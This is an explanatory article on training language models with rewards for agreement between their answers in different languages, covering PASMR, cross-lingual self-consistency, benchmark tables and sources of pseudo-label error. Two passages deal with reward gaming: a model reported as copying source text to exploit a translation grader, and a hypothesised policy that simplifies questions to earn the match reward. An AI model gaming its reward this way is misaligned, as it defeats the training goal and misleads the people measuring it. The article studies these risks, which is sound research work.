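# Training a Language Model by Rewarding Agreement Between Its Answers in Different Languages

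## Reinforcement learning without answer keys, and what a second language adds

Cross-lingual agreement training is a form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model answers the same question in two languages and gets a reward when the answers match, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. The method appeals mainly to people who work on languages that models handle badly, or on questions that have no answer key. Its obvious weakness is that two matching answers can both be wrong.

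### Policy, reward and update

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a given question. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from its probabilities, so the same question can yield different responses on different tries. One complete response drawn during training is a rollout. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and assigns it a number, the reward, commonly 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define the advantage A of a rollout as its reward minus the average reward the policy earns on that question. The policy-gradient update then follows the direction

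∇J = E[ A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where x is the question, y a rollout, π(y | x) the probability the policy gives to that rollout, J the average reward, and E an average over questions and rollouts. In words, each training step makes a rollout more probable in proportion to its advantage, and a negative advantage makes it less probable.

Suppose a policy is asked, "Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many does he have now?" It answers 11 with probability 0.75 and 10 (the sum of all three numbers) with probability 0.25, and four rollouts give 11 three times and 10 once. The reward is 1 for each 11 and 0 for the 10. Subtracting the average reward of 0.75 gives an advantage of +0.25 for each 11 and −0.75 for the 10. If the policy's only parameter were the log-odds of 11 against 10, an update with step size 1 would raise it from 1.10 to 1.29, and the probability of 11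 from 0.75 to about 0.78. Real models have billions of parameters, and an update on one question also shifts their answers to others.

Two training algorithms recur in the experiments on agreement. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for each question and computes each rollout's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore doesn't need a critic, the second network that the older proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains to predict rewards. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an algorithm of the same name that also has no critic, but it uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole training batch, often a thousand rollouts or more from many questions. A variant for reasoning tasks first subtracts each question's mean reward, then divides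 by the standard deviation of the results across the batch.

The choice between GRPO and REINFORCE++ matters when rewards are unreliable. When all rollouts for a question earn 1, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the question's rewards don't affect the update. Under the basic form of REINFORCE++, the same rollouts are still above the batch average, so training keeps making them more probable, whether or not they are correct. If 31 of 32 rollouts earn 1, GRPO gives the remaining one an advantage of about −5.5, because it divides by a small standard deviation. Both algorithms usually include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy.

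### Labels from outside and labels from the model

The rewards for the tennis-ball problem depended on somebody knowing that the answer is 11. A gold label is an answer known to be correct from a source outside the model. In the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that although a program can compare any number of rollouts with the answer key, people must still supply an answer for every new question, and those answers are expensive in expert fields. A pseudo-label comes from the model's own outputs, and the training program treats it as correct even though it may be wrong.

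The simplest source of pseudo-labels is a vote. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample N rollouts for a question and take the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label. The majority-vote reward is 1 for each rollout that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for the rest. They used 64 rollouts for the vote and trained on 32 of them. GRPO needs a group of rollouts per question anyway, so the vote adds little computation. In the tennis-ball example, 11 wins by three to one, so the rewards, advantages and update are the same as with the gold label. If the policy had favored the wrong answer, 10, by three to one, the same arithmetic would have raised the probability of 10 from 0.75 to 0.78.

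The results were better than this circularity suggests. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on the questions of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, without the answers. Its accuracy on those same questions rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. Shafayat and colleagues used a stricter test, competition problems outside the training set. On two of their three training sets, training with the majority-vote reward reached the same peak accuracy as training with gold labels. On the third and hardest set, it reached about 75 percent of the gold-label result before collapse, in which accuracy falls while the self-generated reward stays high.

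A model can learn from its own vote because the majority answer is usually right more often than a single rollout, so rewarding agreement with the majority tends to move the model toward better answers. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning with an outside reward raised the accuracy of the majority answer, but not the share of problems on which at least one of K rollouts was correct. If training mostly raises the frequency of answers the model could already produce, it may need little more than a rough signal of which ones to prefer.

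The hint can be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the errors to chance in small samples and to policies whose most common answer is wrong. More rollouts make the first kind of error less likely and the second kind more likely. For example, suppose a policy always gives either the right answer or a single rival. If it is right 60 percent of the time, a vote among 5 rollouts picks the rival about 32 percent of the time, and a vote among 65 does so about 5 percent of the time. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, those error rates are about 68 percent and 95 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that a wrong majority in the policy is in general impossible to identify without outside supervision, and they direct their remedy at the chance errors.

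A graded alternative to the vote gives each rollout a reward equal to the logarithm of its answer's frequency. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) describes this single-language form before extending it to many languages. In the example, a rollout ending in 11 gets log 0.75, or −0.29, and the one ending in 10 gets log 0.25, or −1.39. The average reward over all rollouts is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers scatter, so it is highest when every rollout agrees. The vote gives zero to a losing answer whether it has 40 percent of the rollouts or 1 percent, while the logarithm gives the more frequent answer a higher reward. The logarithm still doesn't show which answer is correct, a limitation that Yang and colleagues warn about for both agreement and entropy.

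### Why a second language helps

A model's majority-vote answer to a problem may differ between Swahili and English. The usual evidence for this comes from MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), a benchmark introduced in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022). Professional translators put 250 English word problems, each with two to eight steps, into ten other languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Every answer is a number in Arabic numerals, so a program can compare answers across languages without translating them.

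*Align to the Pivot* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2026) introduces PASMR, a method that rewards a model for agreeing with its own English answers. It reports the MGSM scores of several open models before training. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct solved 84.0 percent of the problems in English (210 problems) and 13.2 percent in Swahili (33). The problems are the same in both languages, so the model solved at least 177 in English that it failed in Swahili. For each of these, its English answer would have been a correct pseudo-label for the Swahili question, while a vote among Swahili rollouts would have had little chance of finding that answer.

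How well a stronger language can guide a weaker one depends largely on how accurate the model is in the stronger language. In the same measurements, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 41.2 percent in English, 16.0 in Bengali and 6.8 in Swahili. English is still by far the better guide, but its answers, used as pseudo-labels, would have been wrong on 147 of the 250 problems.

The idea works only if the model's failures in the weaker language come more from the language than from the arithmetic. The 2022 scores suggest that they often did. GPT-3 solved 11.2 percent of the Swahili problems when it reasoned in Swahili, and 37.6 percent when Google Translate first turned the questions into English. In Telugu the figures were 0.4 and 42.8 percent. Not all of the model's knowledge is available in English, either. *Best-of-L* (2025) compared eight rollouts spread over several languages with eight in a single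 language, and found that the mixed set contained a correct answer more often on average. That comparison left out Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, and its baseline was the average across single languages, so it does not show that the mixture beats English alone.

A second benchmark, MSVAMP, tests whether gains carry over to problems from a different source. In *Breaking Language Barriers in Multilingual Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from the English collection SVAMP into nine languages and had native speakers review the translations. Researchers often train on questions from GSM8K, the English collection from which MGSM also comes, so MSVAMP is the more independent test. Both benchmarks are slightly artificial for training without labels, because answer keys exist and the numerical answers are the same in every language.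 This lets researchers run the same training with gold labels and measure how much performance is lost without them.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found translation errors in MGSM's questions and faults in the scripts that read the answers, so older MGSM scores need some care. On the original data, GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. Reading French number formats correctly raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. English also gained a little, which left a gap of 1.2 points. After the repairs, no two languages differed by more than 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smaller models still had a real gap even after the repairs. GPT OSS 20B, an open model, scored 99.6 percent in English and 81.2 percent in Swahili. On grade-school arithmetic, the case for borrowing from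 English therefore depends on small open models, which are also the ones researchers train in these experiments.

Even for those, the reported baselines differ between papers. Elhady and colleagues report 40.2 percent in Spanish for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while *Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports 57.7 percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Base, which has fewer than half the parameters and no instruction training. The gap probably comes from differences in prompts and answer extraction, so some of a training method's improvement over such a baseline may come from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

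The faults that Peter and colleagues found would also directly distort an agreement reward. A program that parses the French "2.000" as 2 would count it as disagreeing with the English "2,000" and withhold the reward from a correct answer. Gemma 3 27B often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali numerals, and its measured accuracy in Bengali rose from 45.2 to 91.2 percent after the repairs, mostly because the new parsing script could handle those numerals. Translation errors cause subtler problems. In one German question, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", which changed the problem and its answer. A model that solved both versions correctly would get no reward for agreement, while one that ignored the German wording might get it.

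### Agreement and "language consistency"

Some papers use a "language consistency reward", which rewards the model for writing in the language of the question and has little to do with agreement between answers. Huang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on German questions, rewarding only correctness. The model stopped reasoning in German, and none of its responses to German test problems stayed in that language. Telling it in the prompt to use German did not fix this. Its accuracy on MMath500, a multilingual set of harder mathematics problems, averaged 61.4 percent over six languages. They then added the consistency reward, giving half of the total reward for a correct answer, judged by gold labels, and half for staying in the question's language. With this change, 99.9 percent of the responses to German problems were in German, but average accuracy fell to 52.0 percent.

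An agreement reward, such as the "cross-lingual self-consistency" of Elhady and colleagues, compares only final answers and ignores the language of the reasoning. Suppose a model reads the tennis-ball problem in Swahili, reasons in English and answers 11. It gets the full agreement reward if it also answers 11 to the English question. The language half of the reward that Huang and colleagues used would give the model nothing for that response, but would give full reward for a fluent Swahili solution that ends in the wrong answer, 10.

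## Rewarding agreement with the model's strongest language

The simplest way to reward agreement is to make one language the standard for all the others. This pivot language is usually English, because most models are most accurate in it. Zhao and colleagues use English as the pivot in PASMR (Pivot-Aligned Self-Feedback Multilingual Reasoning), which they published in January 2026. They treat accuracy in English as an upper limit on accuracy in the other languages, so moving the other answers toward the English ones should raise accuracy overall. The limit roughly held for the three models they trained, although DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct was slightly more accurate in Chinese (82.0 percent on MSVAMP) than in English (80.0) before the training.

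### Writing the question in English first

PASMR begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples. Each example contains a question in the target language, Q_T, its English translation, Q_En, and a worked solution in the target language, A_T. Training minimizes

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(Q_En, A_T | Q_T),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the sum runs over the examples. The probability splits into two factors, P(Q_En | Q_T) and P(A_T | Q_T, Q_En). The model therefore learns to translate the question, and then to solve it in the original language with both versions in view. Special markers surround the English question so that a program can cut it out later.

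*TAPO* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Swahili problem about a robe that needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber. The answer is the total number of bolts, 3. As a PASMR training example, this problem would consist of the Swahili question, the English question between its markers, and a Swahili solution ending in 3. The model learns to write the English question and the Swahili solution when given the Swahili question.

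Other models wrote these examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved questions from GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct translated the questions and solutions into nine languages. After filtering, Zhao and colleagues had 2,048 examples in each of ten languages, including English. They used half for supervised fine-tuning and half for reinforcement learning.

### The match score

During reinforcement learning, the model receives only the Swahili question. It translates the question into English and writes a solution in Swahili, for example one that ends in 3. The training program extracts the English question and gives it to the same model as a new prompt, without the Swahili text. The original response earns a reward of 1 if the English answer is also 3, and 0.1 if the two answers differ. A response with a format error earns 0. REINFORCE++ then updates the model, with a KL penalty that keeps it close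 to the supervised version. Zhao and colleagues built this mainly by changing one file of OpenRLHF, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning.

A reward of 0.1 still discourages mismatches because it is below the batch average. Suppose 70 percent of the rollouts in a batch match and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0.1. Ignoring the KL penalty and per-token calculations, the average reward is 0.73 and the standard deviation is 0.41. A match then gets an advantage of about +0.65 and a mismatch about −1.53. The 0.1 reward mainly distinguishes a well-formed wrong answer from an unreadable one.

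The reward applies to the whole response, so training changes the probability of the English question as well as the Swahili solution. Each rollout also has its own pseudo-label. Two rollouts for the robe problem may contain different English questions, and the program checks each rollout against the answer to its own English question. A majority vote gives all rollouts for a question the same pseudo-label. The pseudo-labels also change over time because the model being trained answers the English questions.

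### How much each stage contributed

Zhao and colleagues tested three models on MGSM and MSVAMP. The table gives average accuracy over the ten languages, in percent. The last three columns show alternative methods, each starting from the supervised model.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Supervised stage | Then agreement reward | Then gold-label reward | Then agreement reward on NumGLUE questions |
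|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MGSM | 27.0 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 48.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MSVAMP | 41.7 | 53.8 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MGSM | 57.8 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MSVAMP | 69.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, MGSM | 61.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, MSVAMP | 70.0 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 |

Most of the improvement on MGSM came from supervised fine-tuning, before the agreement reward was used. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 19.5 of Mistral's 25.5-point gain, 6.9 of Llama's 9.1 points, and 8.7 of DeepSeekMath's 10.6. It also produced most of DeepSeekMath's gain in Swahili, raising its score from 13.2 percent to 44.8 percent, and the agreement reward then raised it to 49.2 percent. The reward accounts for a larger share of the gains on MSVAMP, about a third of Mistral's and all of Llama's.

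Part of the gain from the supervised stage has little to do with translation. Mistral's accuracy on the English MGSM problems rose from 41.2 to 53.6 percent in that stage, although English questions need no translating. The most likely explanation is that Mistral learned from the solutions it imitated. These were generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose accuracy in English Elhady and colleagues measured at 78.6 percent.

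The agreement reward then raised Mistral's English score by another 9.6 points, to 63.2, a larger gain than in any other language, including Swahili (9.2). The reinforcement-learning data also contained English questions, which the model restates in English and has to answer the same way twice. This resembles the single-language consistency rewards of the previous section, so some of PASMR's gain may come from ordinary self-consistency. Training on the other languages could also have helped English. In *MAPO*, She, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained models to make their reasoning in other languages resemble their English reasoning, and English accuracy rose in several of the models even though the preference data contained no English questions.

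On MGSM, the scores from the agreement reward and the gold-label reward were within a point of each other for all three models. The average covers 2,500 answers, so chance could produce a difference of about one point, and these results don't show which reward is better. On MSVAMP, the agreement reward scored 3.7 points higher than the gold-label reward for Mistral and within half a point of it for the other two models. It is unclear why a reward based on the model's own answers would do better than one based on correct answers.

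Zhao and colleagues also cite a larger gap as evidence that aligning with the pivot drives the improvement. On MSVAMP, DeepSeekMath scored 79.1 percent with this alignment, compared with 75.2 percent for another version. However, the version that scored 75.2 percent had learned to solve problems in each language without first writing the question in English, so the two differed in their supervised training as well as their reward. With the same supervised training, a model trained with gold labels scored 78.8 percent.

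The comparison with MAPO also needs care. MAPO uses a separate translation model to score how well a solution in another language matches the English one, then trains the policy to prefer the better matches. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, it raised Mistral's MGSM score only from 27.0 to 30.8 percent. When She and colleagues applied it to models already fine-tuned on translated solutions, their Mistral-based model rose from 58.0 to 67.3, so MAPO may need a better starting point. With Llama on MSVAMP, MAPO did slightly better than PASMR, at 72.2 percent against 71.3. A pipeline that translates the question into English, solves it and translates the answer back also beat PASMR there, at 72.1 percent, without any training.

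All three PASMR models are old by the standards of late 2026, and none exceeded 57.2 percent on the Swahili MGSM problems after training. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) reached 79.2 percent on AfriMGSM, a closely related test. They used gold answers and reference solutions to train a 14-billion-parameter model that its developers had already adapted to African languages. The models differ too much for these results to show much about which reward is better, but PASMR's Swahili scores are well below what current open models can reach.

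### Gold labels in the training data

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as working "without relying on external correct answers or reward models." This is true of the match score, but the filter for the training data used GSM8K's answer key to keep only examples with correct answers.

In the supervised stage, the filter makes this ordinary training with gold labels, since the model imitates solutions that match the answer key. The filter affects the reinforcement-learning stage less directly. The reward uses no gold labels, but the questions are ones that another model solved, so they are easier than a random sample. The policy's English answer is more often right on easier questions, so answers that agree with it are also more often right.

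Suppose the policy answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in English, and the model behind the filter solves 80, including all of those 60. The filter removes the 20 questions that its model fails, which lowers the share of wrong English pseudo-labels from 40 percent to 25 percent (20 of 80). The true figures for GSM8K will differ, but the filter lowers the error rate whenever the two models tend to fail on the same questions.

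The filter makes the near tie with gold labels less impressive. The agreement reward and the gold-label reward can favor different Swahili answers only when the English answer is wrong, and the filter removed many of the questions where that would have happened. Wrong English answers still did some harm. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the target-language answer matched a wrong English answer in 12 to 35 percent of cases.

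The run on out-of-distribution questions (questions from a different source) is stronger evidence. It kept the supervised stage but took the reinforcement-learning questions from tasks 1, 4 and 8 of NumGLUE, a collection of arithmetic reasoning tasks, in ten languages. The questions come from the MAPO project. In their description of that project, She and colleagues selected the tasks and translated the questions, and they mention no step that kept only questions a model could solve.

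Training on the 18,240 NumGLUE examples raised every average in the table above the supervised model's. Llama gained 2.3 points on MGSM and 4.8 on MSVAMP, more than it gained from the filtered GSM8K questions. Mistral gained only 1.6 points on MGSM, compared with 6.0 from the filtered questions, but did as well on MSVAMP as it did with those questions. Agreement can therefore help on questions that nobody has filtered for correctness. The published comparison has no gold-label run on the same NumGLUE questions, which would have shown how much the wrong English answers reduced accuracy. The supervised stage, which produced most of the MGSM gain, still used the filtered solutions.

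Elhady and colleagues used neither the filter nor the imitated solutions. They drew 1,000 GSM8K questions at random, without their answers, and had the model itself translate them. Accuracy still rose, but their reward pools answers from all the languages, so their experiment doesn't directly test PASMR's English-only version.

PASMR's reinforcement-learning stage also improved steadily as Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral more questions per language. Plain fine-tuning on multilingual solutions improved at first and then leveled off, and on MSVAMP its accuracy fell from 48.4 to 45.7 percent. The extra questions also came from the filtered set. Zhao and colleagues did not test the effect of adding more unfiltered questions, which is what someone with many unlabeled questions in a weak language would need to know.

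### When the policy mistranslates the question

In PASMR, the policy translates the question into English before it writes the Swahili solution. The English answer is based only on this translation, and the Swahili solution can also follow it, so a mistranslation can affect both answers. In the robe problem, for example, if the policy drops the word "half", its English question asks about 2 bolts of blue fiber and 2 of white, and the English answer is 4. If the Swahili solution follows the mistranslation, it also ends in 4, and the response receives the full reward for a wrong answer. If the Swahili solution follows the original wording and reaches 3, the two answers differ, and the correct solution receives a reward of 0.1.

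A model can misread a problem and still answer it correctly. In *TAPO*, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Swahili problems with a reward for the correct answer. The model described the robe problem as being about bird cages, with 2 for some birds and half as much space for others, but still gave the correct answer, 3, because it had kept the numbers and the relation between them. Both a match score and a check against the gold label would reward that response, so neither gives the model much reason to learn what the Swahili words mean.

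To measure how much the translations reduce accuracy, Zhao and colleagues replaced the policy's English question with the correct one at test time. The published table labels two of the Mistral rows "without reinforcement learning", but the first must belong to the full model. Its English score is 63.6 percent, close to the full model's 63.2 and far from the supervised model's 53.6, and the rows for the other two models, which are labeled correctly, follow the same order.

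On this reading, correct English questions raised Mistral's average MGSM score from 52.5 to 58.7 percent, Llama's from 66.9 to 75.4, and DeepSeekMath's from 72.4 to 81.4. DeepSeekMath's Swahili score rose from 49.2 to 73.2. Average MSVAMP scores improved much less, by 1.4 to 2.6 points, perhaps because the questions are shorter and easier to translate.

The same test provides some evidence about whether the agreement reward taught the models to translate. If it had, correct English questions should have helped less after reinforcement learning than before. On MGSM, the benefit rose from 5.1 to 6.2 points for Mistral and from 6.9 to 8.5 for Llama, and fell only from 9.9 to 9.0 for DeepSeekMath. The reward seems mostly to have improved how the models solve a question once they have it in English. However, a model that reasons better can also benefit more from a correct question, which would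 hide some progress in translation.

Direct measurements of translation quality fit this reading. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade English translations of the MGSM problems on a scale from 0 to 100. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to translate each problem and then solve it, rewarding only correct answers, its average grade rose from 67.4 to 70.1. Its Swahili grade rose from 7.7 to 19.9, but most of the Swahili translations were still poor. Adding a reward for overlap with a reference translation raised the average to 74.6 and the Swahili grade to 29.3.

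Zhao and colleagues replaced the policy's translations with those of NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model for about 200 languages, and the MGSM averages fell by 0.9 to 1.6 points. They conclude that PASMR makes better use of the model's own alignment between languages. The averages obscure large differences between languages. With the NLLB questions, DeepSeekMath improved from 49.2 to 61.6 percent in Swahili but fell from 69.6 to 59.6 percent in Thai. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the better translator probably depends on the language.

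Newer models have the same weakness. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length, mostly in English, before it answers. On the easiest level of the PolyMath benchmark, it scored 29.3 percent in Swahili and 96.5 in English. Inserting the correct English question at the start of its reasoning raised the Swahili score to 88.0. On the competition-level problems, the Swahili score rose from 28.8 to 50.4, close to the English score of 53.9. The model could solve most of these problems once it understood them. Kang and colleagues also trained detectors to recognize when the model had misunderstood a question. Adding an English translation only in those cases, about 20 percent of the questions, raised the average on the easiest level from 81.1 to 88.0 percent, nearly as high as the 89.4 reached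 by translating every question. A detector of this kind could in principle be used to withhold PASMR's reward from doubtful translations, though none of these experiments tested that.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how often a bad translation earns a reward, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for a related method in *R3S*. Their model translates English questions into another language, then answers each translated question six times in English. The translation earns a reward if at least one answer matches the gold label. Using a separate model to judge the translations, they found that the rate of false positives (incorrect translations that earned the reward) was 5.3 percent and the rate of false negatives (correct translations that earned nothing) was 31.3 percent. When they trained only on questions the model could already solve in English at least a third of the time,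 these rates fell to 2.2 and 5.2 percent.

The false-positive rate in PASMR is probably higher than either figure, because a mistranslated question earns the match score whenever the model gives the same answer twice to the question it wrote. With a gold label, the mistranslation would earn the reward only if it led to the original answer, which is unlikely for hard problems. The R3S measurements used harder competition problems and a different direction of translation, so they don't give the actual rate for PASMR.

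### Could the policy learn to write easier questions?

The match score does not compare the English question with the Swahili original, and the update reinforces the English question whenever the answers match. A policy could therefore learn to write questions that are easier to answer consistently. Suppose a faithful translation of a hard problem leads to matching answers 60 percent of the time, and a version with one condition left out does so 90 percent of the time. The expected rewards are 0.64 and 0.91, so training would favor the simplified version even though it is a different problem. This is an inference from the design, and no published PASMR result shows it happening.

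When Huang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using xCOMET, a neural network that grades translations, the model learned to copy the source text instead of translating it, because xCOMET often gave copies a high score. The grade for its German translations fell from 84.1 to 51.5, and for Swahili it fell to zero. A policy that makes a question easier when translating it could likewise raise its reward with a worse translation, though it would be exploiting the lack of a grader rather than a flaw in one.

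The PASMR training curves are some evidence that the policy did not learn to drop conditions from its questions. Zhao and colleagues tracked how many of the English answers were wrong, and errors became rarer as the reward rose. If the policy had begun to drop conditions, more answers should have been wrong when checked against the original problem. The KL penalty also discourages the policy from moving far from the translations it learned in the supervised stage. Longer training, harder questions or a weaker penalty could still change the outcome, and without gold labels nobody could measure the error rate that would reveal the change.

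One remedy is to start with a correct English question and translate it into the weaker language, as R3S does. A mistranslation then changes the Swahili question, but the English answer still answers the original one. This method requires an English original, so it does not help with questions first written in Swahili. Scoring the translation directly is hard. Liu and colleagues, who developed R3S, give a Korean example in which "parallelogram" was mistranslated as "quadrilateral". COMET, a widely used translation metric, scored the wrong version higher (0.872) than the correct one (0.831).

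Another approach gives the correct English text to a copy of the model, which serves as a teacher. In *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the student write a solution after seeing the question only in the weaker language. The teacher also sees the question in English and an English reference solution, and training moves the student's probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. They tested the method on 17 African languages and counted a problem as solved if any of 12 attempts was right. The share of problems solved rose from 9.1 to 15.5 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 19.4 to 23.6 percent for Qwen3-8B, while GRPO with gold labels barely changed either model's score. A mistranslation by the student can't corrupt the English text that guides the teacher, but the method needs a correct English question and a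 worked solution for every training problem, which is more outside help than the gold labels that PASMR was designed to avoid.

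## Rewarding agreement across many languages

PASMR makes English the standard for every other language, so it also passes on the model's English mistakes. In May 2026, Elhady and colleagues published a more general agreement reward. A rollout's reward rises with how often its answer appears in a target distribution, a tally of the model's own answers to the same question. The tally can count answers in English, in the rollout's own language, or in all the languages together.

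### From entropy to cross-entropy

Let p(y) be the share of rollouts in one language that end in the answer y. The single-language reward described earlier is log p(y), and its average is the negative entropy, −H(p) = Σ p(y) log p(y), where the sum runs over the different answers. Elhady and colleagues replace the frequency inside the logarithm with q(y), the answer's frequency in the target distribution. A rollout ending in y then earns log q(y), and the average becomes

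Σ p(y) log q(y) = −H(p, q).

The cross-entropy H(p, q) equals the entropy of p plus the KL divergence of p from q, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The reward can therefore rise because the answers scatter less or because they move closer to the target. This divergence compares final answers and is separate from the KL penalty on token probabilities, which Elhady and colleagues also use, with a coefficient of 0.001.

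They describe the reward as pushing each language's answers to match the target distribution. For a fixed target, however, the policy gets the highest average reward by always giving the target's most frequent answer. Suppose the target assigns 55 percent probability to one answer and 45 percent to another. A policy that copies those proportions gets an average reward of −0.69, while one that always gives the first answer gets −0.60. Over a long training run, the reward should therefore work much like a majority vote.

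### Three possible targets

Suppose the model answers a problem ten times in English and ten times in Swahili. Seven of the English rollouts give 12 and three give 15. Two of the Swahili rollouts give 12 and eight give 15. Each Swahili rollout then earns the following reward.

| Target distribution | Frequency of 12 | Frequency of 15 | Reward for 12 | Reward for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language (Swahili) | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
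| English | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Both languages pooled | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.80 | −0.60 |

The same-language target is the old single-language reward, and it favors 15, the most common Swahili answer. The English target favors 12. Pooling gives the two languages equal weight, and 15 wins narrowly because the Swahili rollouts agree with one another more than the English ones do. If the correct answer is 12, the pooled target favors the weaker language's wrong answer. The same pooled rewards apply to the English rollouts, so training also makes the model less likely to give the correct answer in English, which it had done seven times out of ten.

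GRPO makes this worse because its advantages don't reflect how narrow the margin was. When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. If the ten Swahili rollouts form one group, each 15 gets an advantage of +0.5 and each 12 gets −2.0 under the pooled target. The advantages are the same under the Swahili target, although the pooled margin is 11 answers to 9 and the Swahili margin is 8 to 2.

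Pooling is safer when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the eight wrong Swahili rollouts had given eight different answers, none of them 15, the pooled frequency of 12 would still be 0.45, but the pooled frequency of 15 would fall to 0.15.

With the English target, an answer that never occurs in English has a frequency of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Elhady and colleagues therefore set a minimum frequency of 0.01, which makes the lowest possible reward −4.61, and found that rewards rarely fell that low during training. The pooled target does not need a minimum, since every rollout's answer is already in the pool.

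### Letting the model translate the questions

Before training began, each model translated the 1,000 unlabeled GSM8K training questions from English itself, which keeps out any knowledge that an external translation system might add. Each training step used 32 questions in ten languages, with 32 rollouts per question in each language, for a total of 10,240 rollouts. The 160 steps amount to about five passes through the questions. Elhady and colleagues kept the sampling temperature, which controls how random the rollouts are, at 0.4 because higher values sometimes made training unstable.

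The translations are finished before training, so the policy can't raise its reward by writing easier questions, as it could in principle under PASMR. The English questions also stay correct, as in R3S. But a mistranslation affects every rollout in that language. If the Swahili version of the robe problem loses the word "half", a model that reads it correctly will answer 4 nearly every time. Because these wrong answers are mostly the same, they carry a lot of weight in the pool.

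Elhady and colleagues defend self-translation with a test in which the model translates each question into English and then solves it. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a vote over 32 such attempts raised average MGSM accuracy from 46.4 to 57.7 percent. This evidence is indirect, because the model translates into English in the test but must translate out of English to produce the training data.

A more direct test replaced the self-translated questions with a quarter of MGSM, which has human translations. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model then reached 43.5 percent instead of 40.9, and the 7-billion model reached 61.2 instead of 59.3. The 14-billion model did not improve. For the 7-billion model, Telugu rose from 24.0 to 32.8 percent and Swahili from 17.6 to 21.2, so poor translations probably lowered scores in the weakest languages. The comparison is imperfect because the human-translated questions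 came from the same benchmark as the test, and the scores listed for self-translation are for all of MGSM, although the test was supposed to cover only the remaining three quarters.

### Gains, losses and the choice of target

With the pooled target, average MGSM accuracy over eleven languages, including English, rose from 33.1 to 40.9 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from 44.2 to 59.3 percent for the 7-billion model, and from 55.2 to 76.9 percent for the 14-billion model. The gain grew with model size, from 7.8 to 15.1 to 21.7 points. Llama-3-8B rose from 51.2 to 65.5 percent over ten languages, close to the 66.9 percent it reached with PASMR, which also used imitated solutions.

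Two scores fell. The 7-billion model dropped from 19.8 to 17.6 percent in Swahili, and the 1.5-billion model from 52.4 to 50.3 percent in English. Each loss amounts to five or six problems out of 250, which could easily be chance. The lack of progress in Swahili is still notable because the method is meant to help weak languages. Elhady and colleagues attribute it to Qwen's poor command of Swahili. Llama, which started higher, improved from 31.6 to 59.2 percent in the language.

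They trained the two smaller Qwen models with each of the three targets:

| Target | 1.5B, average | 1.5B, English only | 7B, average | 7B, English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1 | 52.4 | 44.2 | 78.6 |
| Same language | 38.7 | 55.2 | 48.8 | 66.0 |
| English | 40.4 | 57.8 | 61.0 | 80.8 |
| All languages pooled | 40.9 | 50.3 | 59.3 | 81.8 |

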